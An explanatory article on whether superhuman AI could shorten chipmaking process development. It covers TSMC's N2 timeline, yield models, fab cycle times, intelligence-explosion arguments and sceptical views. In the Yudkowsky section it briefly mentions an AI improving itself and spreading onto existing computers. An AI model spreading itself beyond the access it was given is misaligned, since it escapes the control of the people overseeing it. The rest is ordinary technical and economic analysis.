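# Whether superhuman AI could shorten semiconductor process development

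## How a chipmaking process is developed and where the time goes

Semiconductor process development means finding, and then stabilising, the full sequence of manufacturing steps that makes a new generation of chips. Chipmakers call a generation a node and give it a label such as N3 or N2, which no longer matches any dimension on the chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of N2 in 2025, about six years after research on it started. People who forecast AI progress disagree about how much AI that outperforms the best human engineers could shorten that time. Some think development would take only months, because so much of the work is analysis and decision-making. Others expect it to take nearly as long as it does now, because a wafer takes months to pass through a factory however skilled the engineers are.

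### Recipes, short loops and full runs

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Its machines, called tools, lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and clean and flatten the surface, then repeat this for the next layer. Other tools measure the result between steps. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25.

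The number of steps in a chipmaking process depends on what one counts. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (Hu, Marandi and Modarres, 2026) gives 1,000 to 2,000 steps for nodes of 16 nanometres and below, and 200 to 500 for nodes of 40 nanometres and older. But the lots in the paper's own data, from a fab at roughly 40 nanometres, went through about 1,300 steps each. For a leading node, it is hard to be more precise than "more than a thousand" steps.

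At every step the tool follows a recipe, its list of settings. For a plasma etch, in which an electrically charged gas carves the wafer, the recipe fixes the gas flows, the pressure, the electrical powers and the wafer temperature. The possible combinations may run to many trillions. Engineers typically try about a hundred of them, according to Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, because each trial costs more than a thousand dollars in wafer, tool time and electron microscopy. (Kanarik and colleagues work at Lam Research, which makes etching tools.)

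To test a single step, such as an etch, engineers run a short loop. They take a wafer through only the relevant steps, then cut it open to inspect it or measure it electrically. Results can come back in days. Converge Digest (2025) reported that Rapidus, a young Japanese chipmaker, had its first 2-nanometre transistor results on 10 July 2025, 12 days after the first lot entered its new fab. Getting from working transistors to finished chips takes much more work.

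A full run takes a wafer through every step, building the transistors and all the wiring layers above them, to produce chips that can be powered on and tested. Cycle time is the calendar time from bare silicon to finished chips, including waiting. A learning cycle consists of making wafers, measuring them, finding what went wrong and changing the process. It can use short loops or full runs, and much of the skill in planning is choosing the shortest loop that is enough to answer each question.

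Some process problems can't be detected until hundreds of steps after they occur. Suppose an etch near the start leaves a trace of residue at the bottom of a hole. The wafer passes its measurements because they sample only a few places and mostly check shapes. Later a metal contact fills the hole, more layers cover it, and several of those layers heat the wafer again. Only when the chip has its wiring, hundreds of steps later, can a tester send current through the contact and find that the resistance is too high. By then, many other steps could have caused the same symptom. New materials are also hard to test early. Laura Matz, chief science and technology officer of the supplier Merck KGaA, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* that it is not clear whether a new material works until the fab has fully processed it.

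Hu and colleagues describe such a case from production. Electrical tests on one lot showed a capacitance drifting down while a reading tied to oxide thickness drifted up, both still inside their alarm limits. The evidence suggested that the cause was upstream, in the temperature control of a gas supply. The rest of the line also keeps changing while engineers search for a cause. According to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*, a leading fab constantly adjusts the settings of each tool in the chain based on measurements of the wafers.

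### One node, from research to volume production

TSMC's annual reports give the stage each node has reached, so a reader can follow N2 year by year. TSMC began research and development on N2 in 2019, according to its *2019 Annual Report*. The early work is called pathfinding. Engineers choose a type of transistor and its materials, and use short loops to find out which individual steps look feasible. N2 was TSMC's first node with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps around thin sheets of silicon. N3 still used an upright fin, so TSMC could not simply reuse N3's transistor steps.

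Steps that work individually may fail in sequence, for instance when the heat of a later step disturbs an earlier film. Combining them, which engineers call integration, requires masks (the plates that carry the pattern for each layer), wafers that go through the whole flow, and a test chip or test vehicle to build. heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* points out that first runs typically use small chips with simple SRAM memory cells. Memory is useful here because each cell has an address, so engineers can locate a failed cell and examine it.

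TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* places N2 at this stage in 2020, with test-vehicle design, mask making and pilot runs on silicon. TSMC's *2021 Business Overview* lists the same activities but says the node entered its development phase in 2021. The work may have spanned both years. It needs a real production line, and TSMC keeps part of its Fab 12 for research and development on future nodes.

The fab then sets up a baseline, an agreed version of the full process flow that it runs repeatedly so that the effect of any change is easy to see. According to TSMC's *2022 Annual Report*, N2 moved into baseline setup and yield learning that year, while major customers finished designing the reusable circuit blocks that go into their chips and began testing them on silicon. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* still listed baseline setup as a task, now alongside yield enhancement. By then, the first customer had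 submitted a complete chip design for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

A process has to pass qualification before customers accept it. This includes reliability tests, in which chips run hot and at raised voltage for fixed periods to reveal faults that would otherwise take years to appear. TSMC was evaluating the reliability of its N2 process as early as 2022 and still counted reliability qualification among the main tasks of 2025. Before qualification is complete, a chipmaker can begin risk production, which is early manufacturing for customers who accept that the process may still change. TSMC scheduled risk production of N2 for 2024 and began volume production in 2025, as planned.

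| Stage of N2 at TSMC | Years | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Research and pathfinding, first single steps | 2019 to 2020 or 2021 | 1 to 2 years |
| Test vehicles, masks, pilot runs | 2020 or 2021 to 2022 | 1 to 2 years |
| Baseline setup and yield learning, up to risk production | 2022 to 2024 | 2 years |
| Risk production and final qualification, up to volume production | 2024 to 2025 | 1 year |

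The lengths are differences between calendar years, so any of them could be off by almost a year, and the stages overlap. Yield work continues past the last row of the table. TSMC described N2 as moving from baseline consolidation to yield enhancement in 2025, the same year it began volume production. Each new product then needs its own yield improvement. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time from tape-out to commercial yield at about a year for advanced nodes, compared with three to six months for mature ones.

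The later stages of development seem to have taken about as long for N3, the node before N2. N3 was in baseline setup in 2019, TSMC planned to complete its qualification for risk production in 2021, and volume production began in 2022. That is at least three years, compared with about three for N2. TSMC's spending on research and development rose from NT$91 billion in 2019 to NT$246 billion in 2025, but these stages did not get visibly shorter. This is a poor test of how much extra effort can shorten development, because each node is harder to develop than the last and the money also pays for packaging and work on older processes.

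### Yield and defect density

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, occupies much of those three years. One particle in the wrong place can kill a chip. The defect density, D0, is the average number of such chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A chip of area A therefore catches A × D0 of them on average, and if defects fall independently and evenly at random, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a chip catches none:

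Y = exp(−A × D0)

At a D0 of 0.10, the exponent for a large processor of 8 square centimetres is −0.8 and the yield is about 45%. Halving D0 to 0.05 raises the yield to about 67%, which gives about 50% more good chips from the same wafers. A chip of 1 square centimetre already yields about 90% at a D0 of 0.10, and halving D0 raises that only to about 95%. A process can therefore be good enough for a phone chip while the maker of a large AI processor still has to discard more than half of the chips it pays for.

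Real defects cluster, with several landing on one chip and none on its neighbours. This means more chips work at a given D0 than the simple formula predicts, so manufacturers use other formulas. A common one is the negative binomial, Y = (1 + A × D0/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2 and a D0 of 0.10, it gives a yield of 51% for the large chip.

The simple formula also helps explain why yield learning uses so many wafers. Defect densities from separate steps add up. If 1,000 steps contributed equally to a D0 of 0.10 per square centimetre, each would add 0.0001. On wafers of about 707 square centimetres, that is one killer defect in every 14 wafers. An engineer who wants to know whether a new recipe has halved one step's contribution must run many lots or find a quicker way to detect the defect than counting dead chips. In reality the steps contribute very unequally.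 Early on, a few bad steps cause most of the defects and are easy to identify. Engineers deal with the many small contributions later.

### How many full cycles fit in a year

*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as a typical cycle time at 2 nanometres. That number comes from a presentation by Rapidus, which has an interest in making its rivals look slow. But an article on N2's schedule by the technology news site Tom's Hardware also put cycle times for modern processes at "well over three months".

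If a full learning cycle takes 120 days, not counting the time engineers need to measure, diagnose and decide, a fab that ran cycles one after another would complete about three a year. If the engineers added 30 days to each cycle, it would complete 2.4. N2 spent three years between baseline setup and volume production, enough for seven to nine full cycles in sequence.

The count of seven to nine successive runs leaves out many chances to learn, because a fab starts new lots all the time and has many in the line at once. Engineers also split lots, so that some of the 25 wafers get a different recipe at a given step, and they run short loops alongside. The cycle time still delays what they learn. A lot that starts today can benefit from every wafer that has already finished, but it can take only partial lessons from the four months of wafers still in the line. The 120-day cycle could be shorter,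 because it includes a good deal of waiting. Rapidus claims 50 days for its own line and 15 for urgent lots, which would allow seven and 24 successive runs a year, respectively, though it does not plan mass production until 2027.

It is harder to establish how long the thinking takes. In their 40-nanometre fab, Hu and colleagues measured an average of 15.2 hours to trace a fault to its root cause with conventional methods, and 4.7 hours with an AI system they designed. Both figures are small compared with 120 days. But the test covered production faults in a mature process, with years of resolved cases to consult. An engineer on a new node may face a failure that nobody has seen before, and may need several more experiments just to tell two explanations apart. TSMC's calendar doesn't show how much of the six years was spent waiting for wafers and how much was spent waiting for engineers to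 analyse finished ones. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from different guesses about that split.

### What it means to compress development, and with which AI

Compressing process development means shortening the time from the start of work on a node to stable yield. Companies rarely announce when they reach stable yield, so the start of volume production has to serve as a rough stand-in.

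Developing a process is different from designing a chip. Designers draw circuits for a process that exists or soon will, and their work also takes a long time. Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus gives about three years from concept to shipment for a dedicated chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, the first version that comes back from the fab rarely goes into production. Every revision needs new masks and adds months. AI that designed chips in a week would lead to better chips on today's node, but it would bring the next node closer only by finishing customers' designs and test chips sooner.

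Building factories is separate from developing a process, because it expands production using a process that already works. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC aims to have N2 in mass production at five facilities within the first year, and SemiWiki reports that the company plans to raise 2-nanometre capacity by about 70% between 2026 and 2028. This expansion would increase the number of chips made per year, but even many more N2 fabs might not make A14, TSMC's next full node, arrive any sooner.

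Rapidus derives its process from one that IBM announced in 2021. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024 to learn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, and about 80 of them later returned to Japan to transfer and tune it. Mass production in 2027 would come six years after IBM's announcement, a span close to TSMC's. But those six years also include founding the company and building its fab, so they are weak evidence of how long the process alone would have taken.

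TSMC releases a new node every two or three years, although each takes about six years to develop, because it develops several at once. N5 entered volume production in 2020, N3 in 2022 and N2 in 2025. A14 was in baseline setup in 2024, before N2 had reached volume production, and in 2025 TSMC had exploratory studies under way for nodes beyond A14. A company with abundant AI engineers might run more such projects side by side and release nodes more often. That would matter a great deal commercially, but it would not shorten the development of any single node.

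People in this debate also assume different kinds of AI. The essay *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* assumes AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. The essay is about growth in chip production, but the assumption also applies to process development. AI that is only faster than people shortens the time between receiving a measurement and sending the fab its next instruction. If it chooses the same experiments a human team would, the number of runs and the time each run takes stay the same.

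AI with better judgement would choose different experiments, and so might need fewer of them. Kanarik and colleagues had six process engineers develop the same etch in a simulator. The three with more than seven years of experience spent about half as much as the three with less than one year to make the same progress. Six people and one simulated step are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the result does show that good judgement can reduce the number of wafers needed. It does not show how much further an AI with better judgement than the best human could reduce that number.

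The term "superhuman AI" covers both this speed and this judgement at desk work. Robots are a separate assumption. Without them, AI would still need a technician to open a vacuum chamber, replace a worn part or prepare a sample for the microscope, and would have to wait until one was free. Capable robots would remove that wait and could work through the night, but a film would still take as long to grow.

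## The case that AI would shorten development greatly

People who expect AI to cut process development from years to months usually think that engineers' reasoning sets the pace of chip progress. In their view, wafers and tools matter too, but a better engineer needs fewer of them, and AI could supply engineers who are better, faster and far more numerous. The writers who developed this view mostly discuss how fast computing improves, and seldom the schedule of a particular node, so their numbers have to be converted before they can be applied to the six years that N2 took.

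### Machine researchers on faster chips

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His premise fits chip design well but process development less well, because part of developing a process is making wafers and waiting for them.

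Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, applied the idea to computing speed in a 1996 essay. In its opening lines, quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he asks what happens to a two-year doubling time once AIs running on the computers do the research. If a doubling takes two years of work, researchers who think twice as fast finish the next one in a year, their successors finish in six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, after which computing speed would be infinite. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified assuming the doubling would continue for ever.

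Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a more careful version. Let s be the amount of thinking that the researchers have done, measured in their own subjective time. Chip speed has grown exponentially with the work of human researchers, so it grows as e^s. If the researchers run on those chips, they also think at that speed, and

ds/dt = e^s, which gives s = −ln(c − t)

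Here c is a constant that depends on the starting speed, and s becomes infinite when t reaches c. The equation includes only the time spent thinking.

Yudkowsky argues that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, reflects how fast human engineers solved a series of increasingly difficult problems. Faster engineers should solve the same problems sooner. For the pace to stay the same, chips would have to become much harder to develop just as AIs took over the work, which would be a strange coincidence. As an extreme case, he asks whether a mind a million times as fast as a human, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still take 18 months to develop its next generation of computers.

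The extreme case is a good reason to expect some speed-up, but it is little help in estimating how much. If half of N2's six years of development was spent waiting for wafers, even this mind would need three years.

Yudkowsky expects that researchers running on ever faster chips would soon be waiting for slow robotic hands to carry out their experiments. He writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he doubts that most research is like astronomy, because most laboratories close at night so people can sleep, and nobody would let the equipment stand idle if it were the scarce resource. By this test, a leading fab looks more like a telescope than an ordinary laboratory, since it runs day and night. Its engineers go home, though, so a wafer that finishes in the evening may wait until morning for someone to decide what to do with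 it.

Yudkowsky did more than any other writer to popularise the hardware argument, but by 2013 he no longer thought that Moore's Law would play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He expected an AI to improve its own algorithms and spread to existing computers first, because waiting for new chips from a conventional factory would be too slow. He thought it might later use molecular nanotechnology to bypass such factories.

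### The chip technology feedback loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, revisits the hardware argument and quantifies it. It describes a "chip technology feedback loop", in which AI does all the cognitive research and design work at companies such as TSMC, the AI chip designer NVIDIA, and ASML, which builds the machines that print a chip's finest layers. This research lets the same number of factories make better chips. Developers use the chips to train and run better AI, which does more and better research. Using robots to build more factories is a separate loop, so this one assumes something close to superhuman AI without robots.

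Forethought expects that putting a new technology into factories would take months, and that producing a stock of chips would take many months more. It gives about three months for training a leading AI model and years for building a fab. A few months looks very short for introducing a new technology, since N2 took about three years to go from baseline setup to volume production. The figure makes sense only if Forethought is counting from when the process is nearly finished and treating the earlier years of development as research.

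Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate how productive that research would be. Their measure is r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For chips, output is computing per dollar. Cumulative input is all the effort so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

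Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. In the simplest model, where research effort grows in proportion to output, each doubling of cumulative input takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That means each doubling takes the same time as the last at r = 1, half as long at r = 2, and about 1.4 times as long at r = 0.5.

Past growth rates provide an estimate of r. If research input grows steadily at g percent a year, output grows at r × g percent, so r is the growth rate of output divided by that of input. For example, if research input grew by 7% a year and computing per dollar by 35%, r would be 5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a figure of about 5, taken from an earlier report by Davidson. The slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) use the same value for Moore's Law and credit it to Bloom and colleagues,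 who studied how research productivity changes over time. At that value, doubling all the research ever done on chips would raise computing per dollar 32-fold. This is a very high return compared with productivity in the economy as a whole, for which the slides put r at only 0.32.

But all the inputs to chip research grew during those decades. Companies paid for more engineers, and also for more tools and more test wafers. An AI workforce would multiply only the thinking. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore assume that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs, and reduce r from 5 to 3. The reduction corresponds to a standard formula in economics:

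effective research = thought^0.6 × physical inputs^0.4

Doubling thought alone multiplies effective research by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If r is 5 for effective research, computing per dollar then rises by a factor of 2^3, or 8, instead of the 32 that would result from doubling effective research.

The next adjustment roughly doubles r, to 6, because better chips let a company both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones, so doubling computing per dollar should more than double the research that AI can do. Davidson and colleagues then lower r to about 4 because the easy discoveries are made first, and lower it further, without giving a number, because some experts think present chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. According to the slides, the record of Moore's Law shows no sign of falling returns, so the reduction to 4 may be too cautious. Davidson and colleagues judge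 r to be "comfortably above 1" and put the chance that this loop alone would accelerate at very roughly 65%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They describe the exercise as a rough research note.

The 60% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Starting from an r of 5, and even without the later upward adjustment, r would fall below 1 only if thought made up less than a fifth of the inputs. The formula matters much more, because it assumes thought can replace physical inputs without limit, so enough thinking could produce any amount of progress from a fixed supply of wafers. Nobody who works on a process believes that literally, but we can't tell from the historical record where it stops being true, because thought and wafers grew together.

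These estimates of r also leave open how long a node takes to develop, because r relates computing per dollar to effort and includes no minimum time for any step. Suppose AI found a process that gave ten times the usual improvement but still took six years to develop. Computing per dollar would rise much faster than it does today, and progress might well accelerate, even though the process arrived no sooner. Forethought could therefore be right about acceleration even if the sceptics are right about development time.

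### Room for improvement and shorter delays

A feedback loop can continue only while there is room for improvement. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient. The estimate is based on Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought allows ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times today's figure of about 10^13. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

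Only about two of the six orders of magnitude lie within the current paradigm of chip technology. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this paradigm allows a 200-fold gain, which would still be large. If energy efficiency responded to research as computing per dollar has, with an r of 3 for thought alone, a 200-fold gain would require about two and a half doublings of cumulative thought, meaning that the total thinking people have ever done about chips would have to grow about sixfold. An AI workforce many times larger than today's engineering staff could do that quickly if thinking were all it took, which is much of the optimistic case's appeal.

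The remaining four orders of magnitude would need a different kind of chip, presumably with new devices and materials. Forethought's own account gives less reason to expect this step to be fast. It says that new chip designs can often go into production immediately, whereas ASML's improvements have to wait for new machines to be built and installed in fabs. Basic materials science sometimes takes much longer to have an effect. Forethought gives this little weight because it thinks materials science drives only a small part of progress. That may be true within the current paradigm, but it seems doubtful for a move beyond it.

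Forethought mainly argues that the delays would shrink. AI would take over the quickest parts of the work first, and the resulting progress would produce better AI, which would find ways to shorten the slower parts. How soon this happens depends on what AI can achieve through software alone. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, much of it within months, and the resulting AI shortens chipmaking delays before they hold up progress. In another, software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude, and the feedback loop between better AI and better chips starts slowly.

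As a theoretical extreme, Forethought considers chips that take a day to make. Its evidence that this might be possible is that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, within days, though it grants that the comparison may not carry over to general-purpose chips. It offers little detail about the range between that extreme and the present 120-day cycle. It mentions inventing faster ways to build factories, but doesn't examine which steps of chipmaking could be shortened. The claim that very capable AI would shorten the delays is reasonable as a general expectation, but it is not yet an estimate.

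### Learning more from each wafer

Even if wafers can't go through the fab much faster, AI could shorten development by needing fewer rounds of experiments. Yudkowsky makes the general argument in reply to the objection that slow apparatus would hold AI back. He imagines a civilisation shut in a box, working to "extract every last iota of inference out of every bit of sensory data", and adds that a modern AI would begin with vast amounts of data people had already collected. Fabs have plenty of such data, because every lot leaves behind tool logs and measurements from more than a thousand steps, and engineers have time to study only a fraction of them.

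Better inference could greatly reduce the number of wafers needed to test a recipe. In the earlier yield example, one of 1,000 steps caused an average of one killer defect per 14 wafers, while all the steps together caused about 70 per wafer. Suppose an engineer tests a recipe that halves the defects from that step. If the engineer can only count total defects, random variation would hide the improvement unless the test used about 450,000 wafers with each recipe, enough to make the expected difference twice its standard error. If an AI could use the tool logs and each defect's position and appearance to tell which step caused it, it could ignore defects from the other 999 steps, and about 340 wafers with each recipe would be enough.

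Better reasoning has made the experiment more than a thousand times smaller. But further analysis of the same wafers would achieve little, because they contain only about 24 relevant defects with the old recipe and 12 with the new one. A good engineer would then change the experiment, for instance by printing a test pattern that repeats the vulnerable feature many times, so that each wafer produces more defects to count. The experiment might then need only a few wafers, but someone would still have to make them.

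Diagnosis could also take fewer runs. Ten yes-or-no test results are enough to identify one faulty step among 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. Engineers can give each of the 25 wafers in a lot a different combination of recipes, so in principle a single run could supply all ten results. But this would mean changing about half the suspect steps on each wafer, and the wafer would still have to work. The results would also have to be reliable, and the fault would have to come from a single step, not an interaction between two. An AI that understood the process well could rule out most of the suspect steps beforehand and test the rest by changing far fewer steps on each wafer.

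Theory can make some experiments unnecessary. If an engineer can work out that a film will crack in a later heating step, nobody needs to process a wafer to find out. Experienced engineers already save wafers this way, which may partly explain the senior engineers' advantage in Kanarik and colleagues' simulated etch. An AI with a better grasp of the physics should be able to rule out more experiments.

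All of this depends on whether the relevant information exists. A superhuman analyst might notice a slight irregularity in the etching tool's logs and suspect residue at the bottom of a hole months before a human would. But if the logs were normal and no tool had measured the right place, the analyst would have no evidence of the residue.

Many copies of an AI could also work at once, with one assigned to every wafer or tool and all of them sharing what they found. No human team can give each wafer that much attention. However, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that this is possible without limit. Epoch AI rejects that assumption but still thinks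 automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. In process development, the limit could arrive early, because a thousand copies might examine a finished lot and agree on the best next experiment in an hour, but they would all then have to wait for the same wafers.

AI could also speed up development by pooling knowledge that companies now hold separately. A chemical supplier such as Merck KGaA often doesn't know how its material behaves in a customer's full process, a toolmaker knows its own step best, and the chipmaker keeps its yield data from both. An AI with access to everyone's records could reject some materials much earlier. Copying what it had learned to another site would also be easier than sending engineers to Albany, as Rapidus did. But companies keep these records secret for commercial reasons, which would remain however intelligent the AI was. Some of the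 knowledge may not be in the records. Forethought notes that chip researchers often pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, and gives this as one reason AI would take over chip research later than software research.

### From computing per dollar to months

Forethought's treatment of experiments is harder to accept than its figure for r. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues classify chip technology as "virtual" by their definition, and infer that better AI leads straightforwardly to better chip technology. They say that hardware experiments must take place in the physical world, but use this only to explain why automation would come later. Their definition leaves these experiments outside the loop, even though they would still be physical after automation and take up much of the time in process development.

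Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* had allowed for such limits. In its economic model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same, though output can grow further once technology improves. This illustrates how much the results depend on whether cognitive labour can replace equipment in the model.

The 2025 slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues return to the more generous assumption that r is 5. This gives hardware research so much weight in their model that automating a fifth of its tasks would make economic growth explosive, even with no automation elsewhere. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on this research, gives a threshold of 13% if automation proceeds equally in all sectors. The slides list bottlenecks, the cost of adjusting capital and the time needed to build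 things among the model's omissions. Those omissions may be acceptable in a first model of the whole economy, but most of the disagreement about chip factories is over these factors.

More recent estimates have not filled the gap. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes infinite within six years. It reports that this result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a sensible answer when the bottleneck is a task that AI has not yet learned to do, but it is less convincing when the bottleneck is a reliability test of fixed length, which takes as long for an AI as for a person. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves modelling software, hardware and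 data research separately to future work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) observes that better chips already power better chip design tools. That loop did not make growth explosive, but the paper suggests that the difference this time may be how much of the research AI would do.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Forethought does not claim that process development would speed up by the same factor of ten, but as a rough illustration, that speedup would cut N2's six years to about seven months. At 120 days per cycle, seven months is too short for two full runs in succession, whereas N2 had time for at least seven. AI would have to get almost everything right on the first full run, or the fab would have to become much faster.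 Fitting seven runs into seven months would require a cycle of about 30 days and leave no time for anything else.

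## The case that physical iteration sets the pace

Sceptics doubt that any engineer, human or artificial, could get a new process right on the first full run. They can accept that AI will become an excellent engineer and still argue that nobody knows how a new process behaves until wafers have gone through it, which takes months each time.

### Experiments take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made the general argument in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He says people who expect a smarter-than-human AI to solve problems such as cancer and ageing almost at once confuse intelligence with work. To find out how cells age, biologists need experiments on living things, which take days, months or years however fast anyone can think. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles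 without a collider. Kelly accepts that a computer model of a cell could run much faster than the cell, but says researchers would have to check the model at the cell's own pace.

Physical limits set the pace of some parts of process development. Engineers can't be sure of the result of a reliability test, for example, until its fixed period ends. The 120 days that a wafer spends in the fab are less fixed than the speed of a cell's metabolism, because the wafer spends much of that time waiting for a free tool, and a chipmaker can shorten the wait.

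Kelly does expect a super AI to speed up discovery, hopefully by a lot, and to ask questions that no human would. An AI that developed a node in one year instead of six would still have waited for its experiments, as he says it must. His argument rules out developing a new node in a week, but it doesn't establish whether development would take one year or five.

When Kelly reissued the essay on Substack, a reader replied that scientists now experiment on digital twins, detailed computer models of physical systems, and that doing so is itself a kind of thinking. The reader added that a model never covers everything. In a fab, the gaps are likely to be widest for new materials and structures, because engineers have few wafers to check the model against.

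### What engineers can learn only from wafers

John Coleman's essay *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is the most detailed sceptical account of chipmaking itself. Coleman develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States and has spent more than three years building AI for fabs, though he warns that companies keep much of the relevant data secret. He wrote the essay with heavy use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, so it dates from then or later. Its opening lines appear on his page on the web forum LessWrong, *John Coleman's Shortform*.

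Coleman assumes an AI that does desk work at ten times human speed, and expects it to analyse defects, trace their causes and tune settings much faster than engineers do now. He argues that it would still need wafers to analyse because process steps affect one another in ways that models do not fully capture. A change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. A process of 1,000 steps contains about 500,000 pairs of steps, too many to test, so engineers have to judge which ones to worry about. An AI might judge better, but if it overlooked a pair, it would probably find out from a wafer.

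Other failures appear only in volume production. Coleman says a pattern can do well on test wafers and still fail once the fab runs a thousand wafers a day. This could be partly because some faults are rare. A trial of 100 wafers has an 82% chance of missing a fault that ruins one wafer in 500, but at a thousand wafers a day that fault ruins about two wafers daily. A chipmaker in a hurry can run a bigger trial, so rare faults add more expense than delay. Faults caused by wear are harder to find quickly. If a part inside a tool starts to shed particles after two months of use, the fab may have to run the tool for two months to find out.

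Coleman adds that a fab's sensors often fail to capture the signal an AI would need, and that nobody can simulate a type of defect that has never been seen. Laura Matz's remark that a new material can be proven only on a fully processed wafer supports him. Coleman's weakest reason is that quantum effects make the behaviour of 3-nanometre chips unpredictable. Physicists can calculate quite well how electrons tunnel through a thin barrier when they know its exact structure, but engineers seldom know exactly what structure the fab has made.

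Some processes also have an inherent duration. Coleman's examples include chemical reactions, reliability qualification and running new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that are slow to appear. He also lists concrete, which takes around a month to reach full strength, but that delay affects building a fab and hardly matters for developing a process on an existing line.

These reasons make a convincing case that process development will still need wafers, but they are much weaker evidence of how many. If step 50 can spoil step 350, somebody has to run both steps, but a team that understood the chemistry might need one attempt where another team would need five.

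### An estimate about output

Coleman's headline figures are about the number of chips produced. He starts from a projection by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, that the world's capacity for leading-edge chips (7 nanometres and below) will grow by 14% a year. With the AI he assumes, he thinks it would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year. For chips of all kinds, he expects annual growth to rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. Both ranges are the baseline growth rate multiplied by 1.2 and 1.3.

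If leading-edge capacity grew 20 to 30% faster than projected, it would be only about 8 to 11% above the projection after three years. It would reach the level projected for the third year six to eight months early.

These figures already allow for capable humanoid robots. Coleman thinks robots would add little, because leading fabs process wafers automatically and need people mainly for maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test it for months before trusting it. He also considers such robots extremely unlikely within ten years if humans do the research. That forecast may be too pessimistic for a world with superhuman AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoid robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies.

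Coleman says his 20 to 30% figure is a guess. He is 70 to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, but much less confident about how AI would affect production. He asks about the next decade, but his figure covers only the next two to three years. It could hardly be large over so short a period. According to the essay, an EUV machine has a lead time of 12 to 18 months and a fab takes 18 to 38 months to build, so most of the capacity that will exist in two years must already be on order or under construction.

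The essay also gives ASML's shipments of EUV machines as about 65 a year in one place and about 65 a quarter in another. Coleman says he would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, but at 65 a quarter, ASML would already be shipping 260 a year.

Even a correct forecast of output would not show how long a process takes to develop. Development needs far fewer machines than mass production, so the strongest limits on output that Coleman identifies may barely slow development. His most relevant point about development is that leading fabs have historically needed one to two years of repeated wafer runs to bring up yield. He thinks AI would dramatically speed up the analysis of each run, but he doesn't say how much of that time the analysis takes.

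### Faster engineers and better ones

In the essay, Coleman treats AI mainly as a faster engineer. He suggests that some engineering work might go 100 to 1,000 times faster, at which point desk work would no longer cause delays. He says little about the wafer runs that a better engineer might avoid, which could matter more. Suppose a learning cycle takes 150 days, including 30 for analysis and decisions, and a node needs seven cycles in a row, or about 2.9 years. Making analysis and decisions instant would reduce that to 2.3 years. If better-chosen experiments reduced the number of cycles to three, the total would fall to 1.2 years, even with analysis and decisions as slow as before.

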